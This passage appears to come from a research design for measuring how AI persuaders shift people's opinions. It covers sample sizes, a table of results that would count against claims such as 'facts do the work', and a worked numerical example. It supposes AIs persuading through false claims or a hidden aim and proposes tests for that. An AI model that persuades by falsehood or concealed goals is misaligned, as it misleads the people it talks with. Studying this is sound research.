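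Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between two effects, such as the AI's effects on people who have and haven't read the file, takes about twice as many people per group. Eleven groups of 1,400 would total 15,400 participants, a fifth of the number in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

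Each claim about AI persuasion could fail in its own way:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Facts do the work | AIs limited to the file move people who have just read it nearly as far as people who haven't |
| The facts are accurate | AIs with no limit are much more persuasive than AIs limited to the file, and make many more false claims |
| People end up better informed | People who heard one side end up further than they began from the opinion of those who read the whole file |
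| Style does the work | AIs barely move people who have read the file, and other people's attitudes change only as their beliefs would predict |
| The influence depends on a hidden aim | Showing people the instructions makes no difference |

If the AI still had a large effect on people who had read the file, that would be strong evidence against the information account, because the AI would have told them nothing new. Defenders of the account could reply that the AI reminded people of facts they had forgotten or explained why the facts mattered. The questions about facts would test the first reply, but not the second. Finding little effect would be less decisive, because reading the file could have made people's opinions firmer.

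The results could also support one claim and count against another. Suppose support averages 50 at the start and 56 among people who read the whole file. Among people who read the unrelated article, support ends at 61 for those who hear the case for the measure and 41 for those who hear the case against it, a directional shift of 10. Among people who read the file first, the two groups end at 58 and 54, a directional shift of 2. Facts would then seem to explain about 80% of the AI's influence. But the people who read the unrelated article and heard the case against would end 15 points from the informed opinion, having started 6 points away. If they differed from the informed readers only because they lacked facts, their third rating, given after they had read the whole file, should be close to 56.
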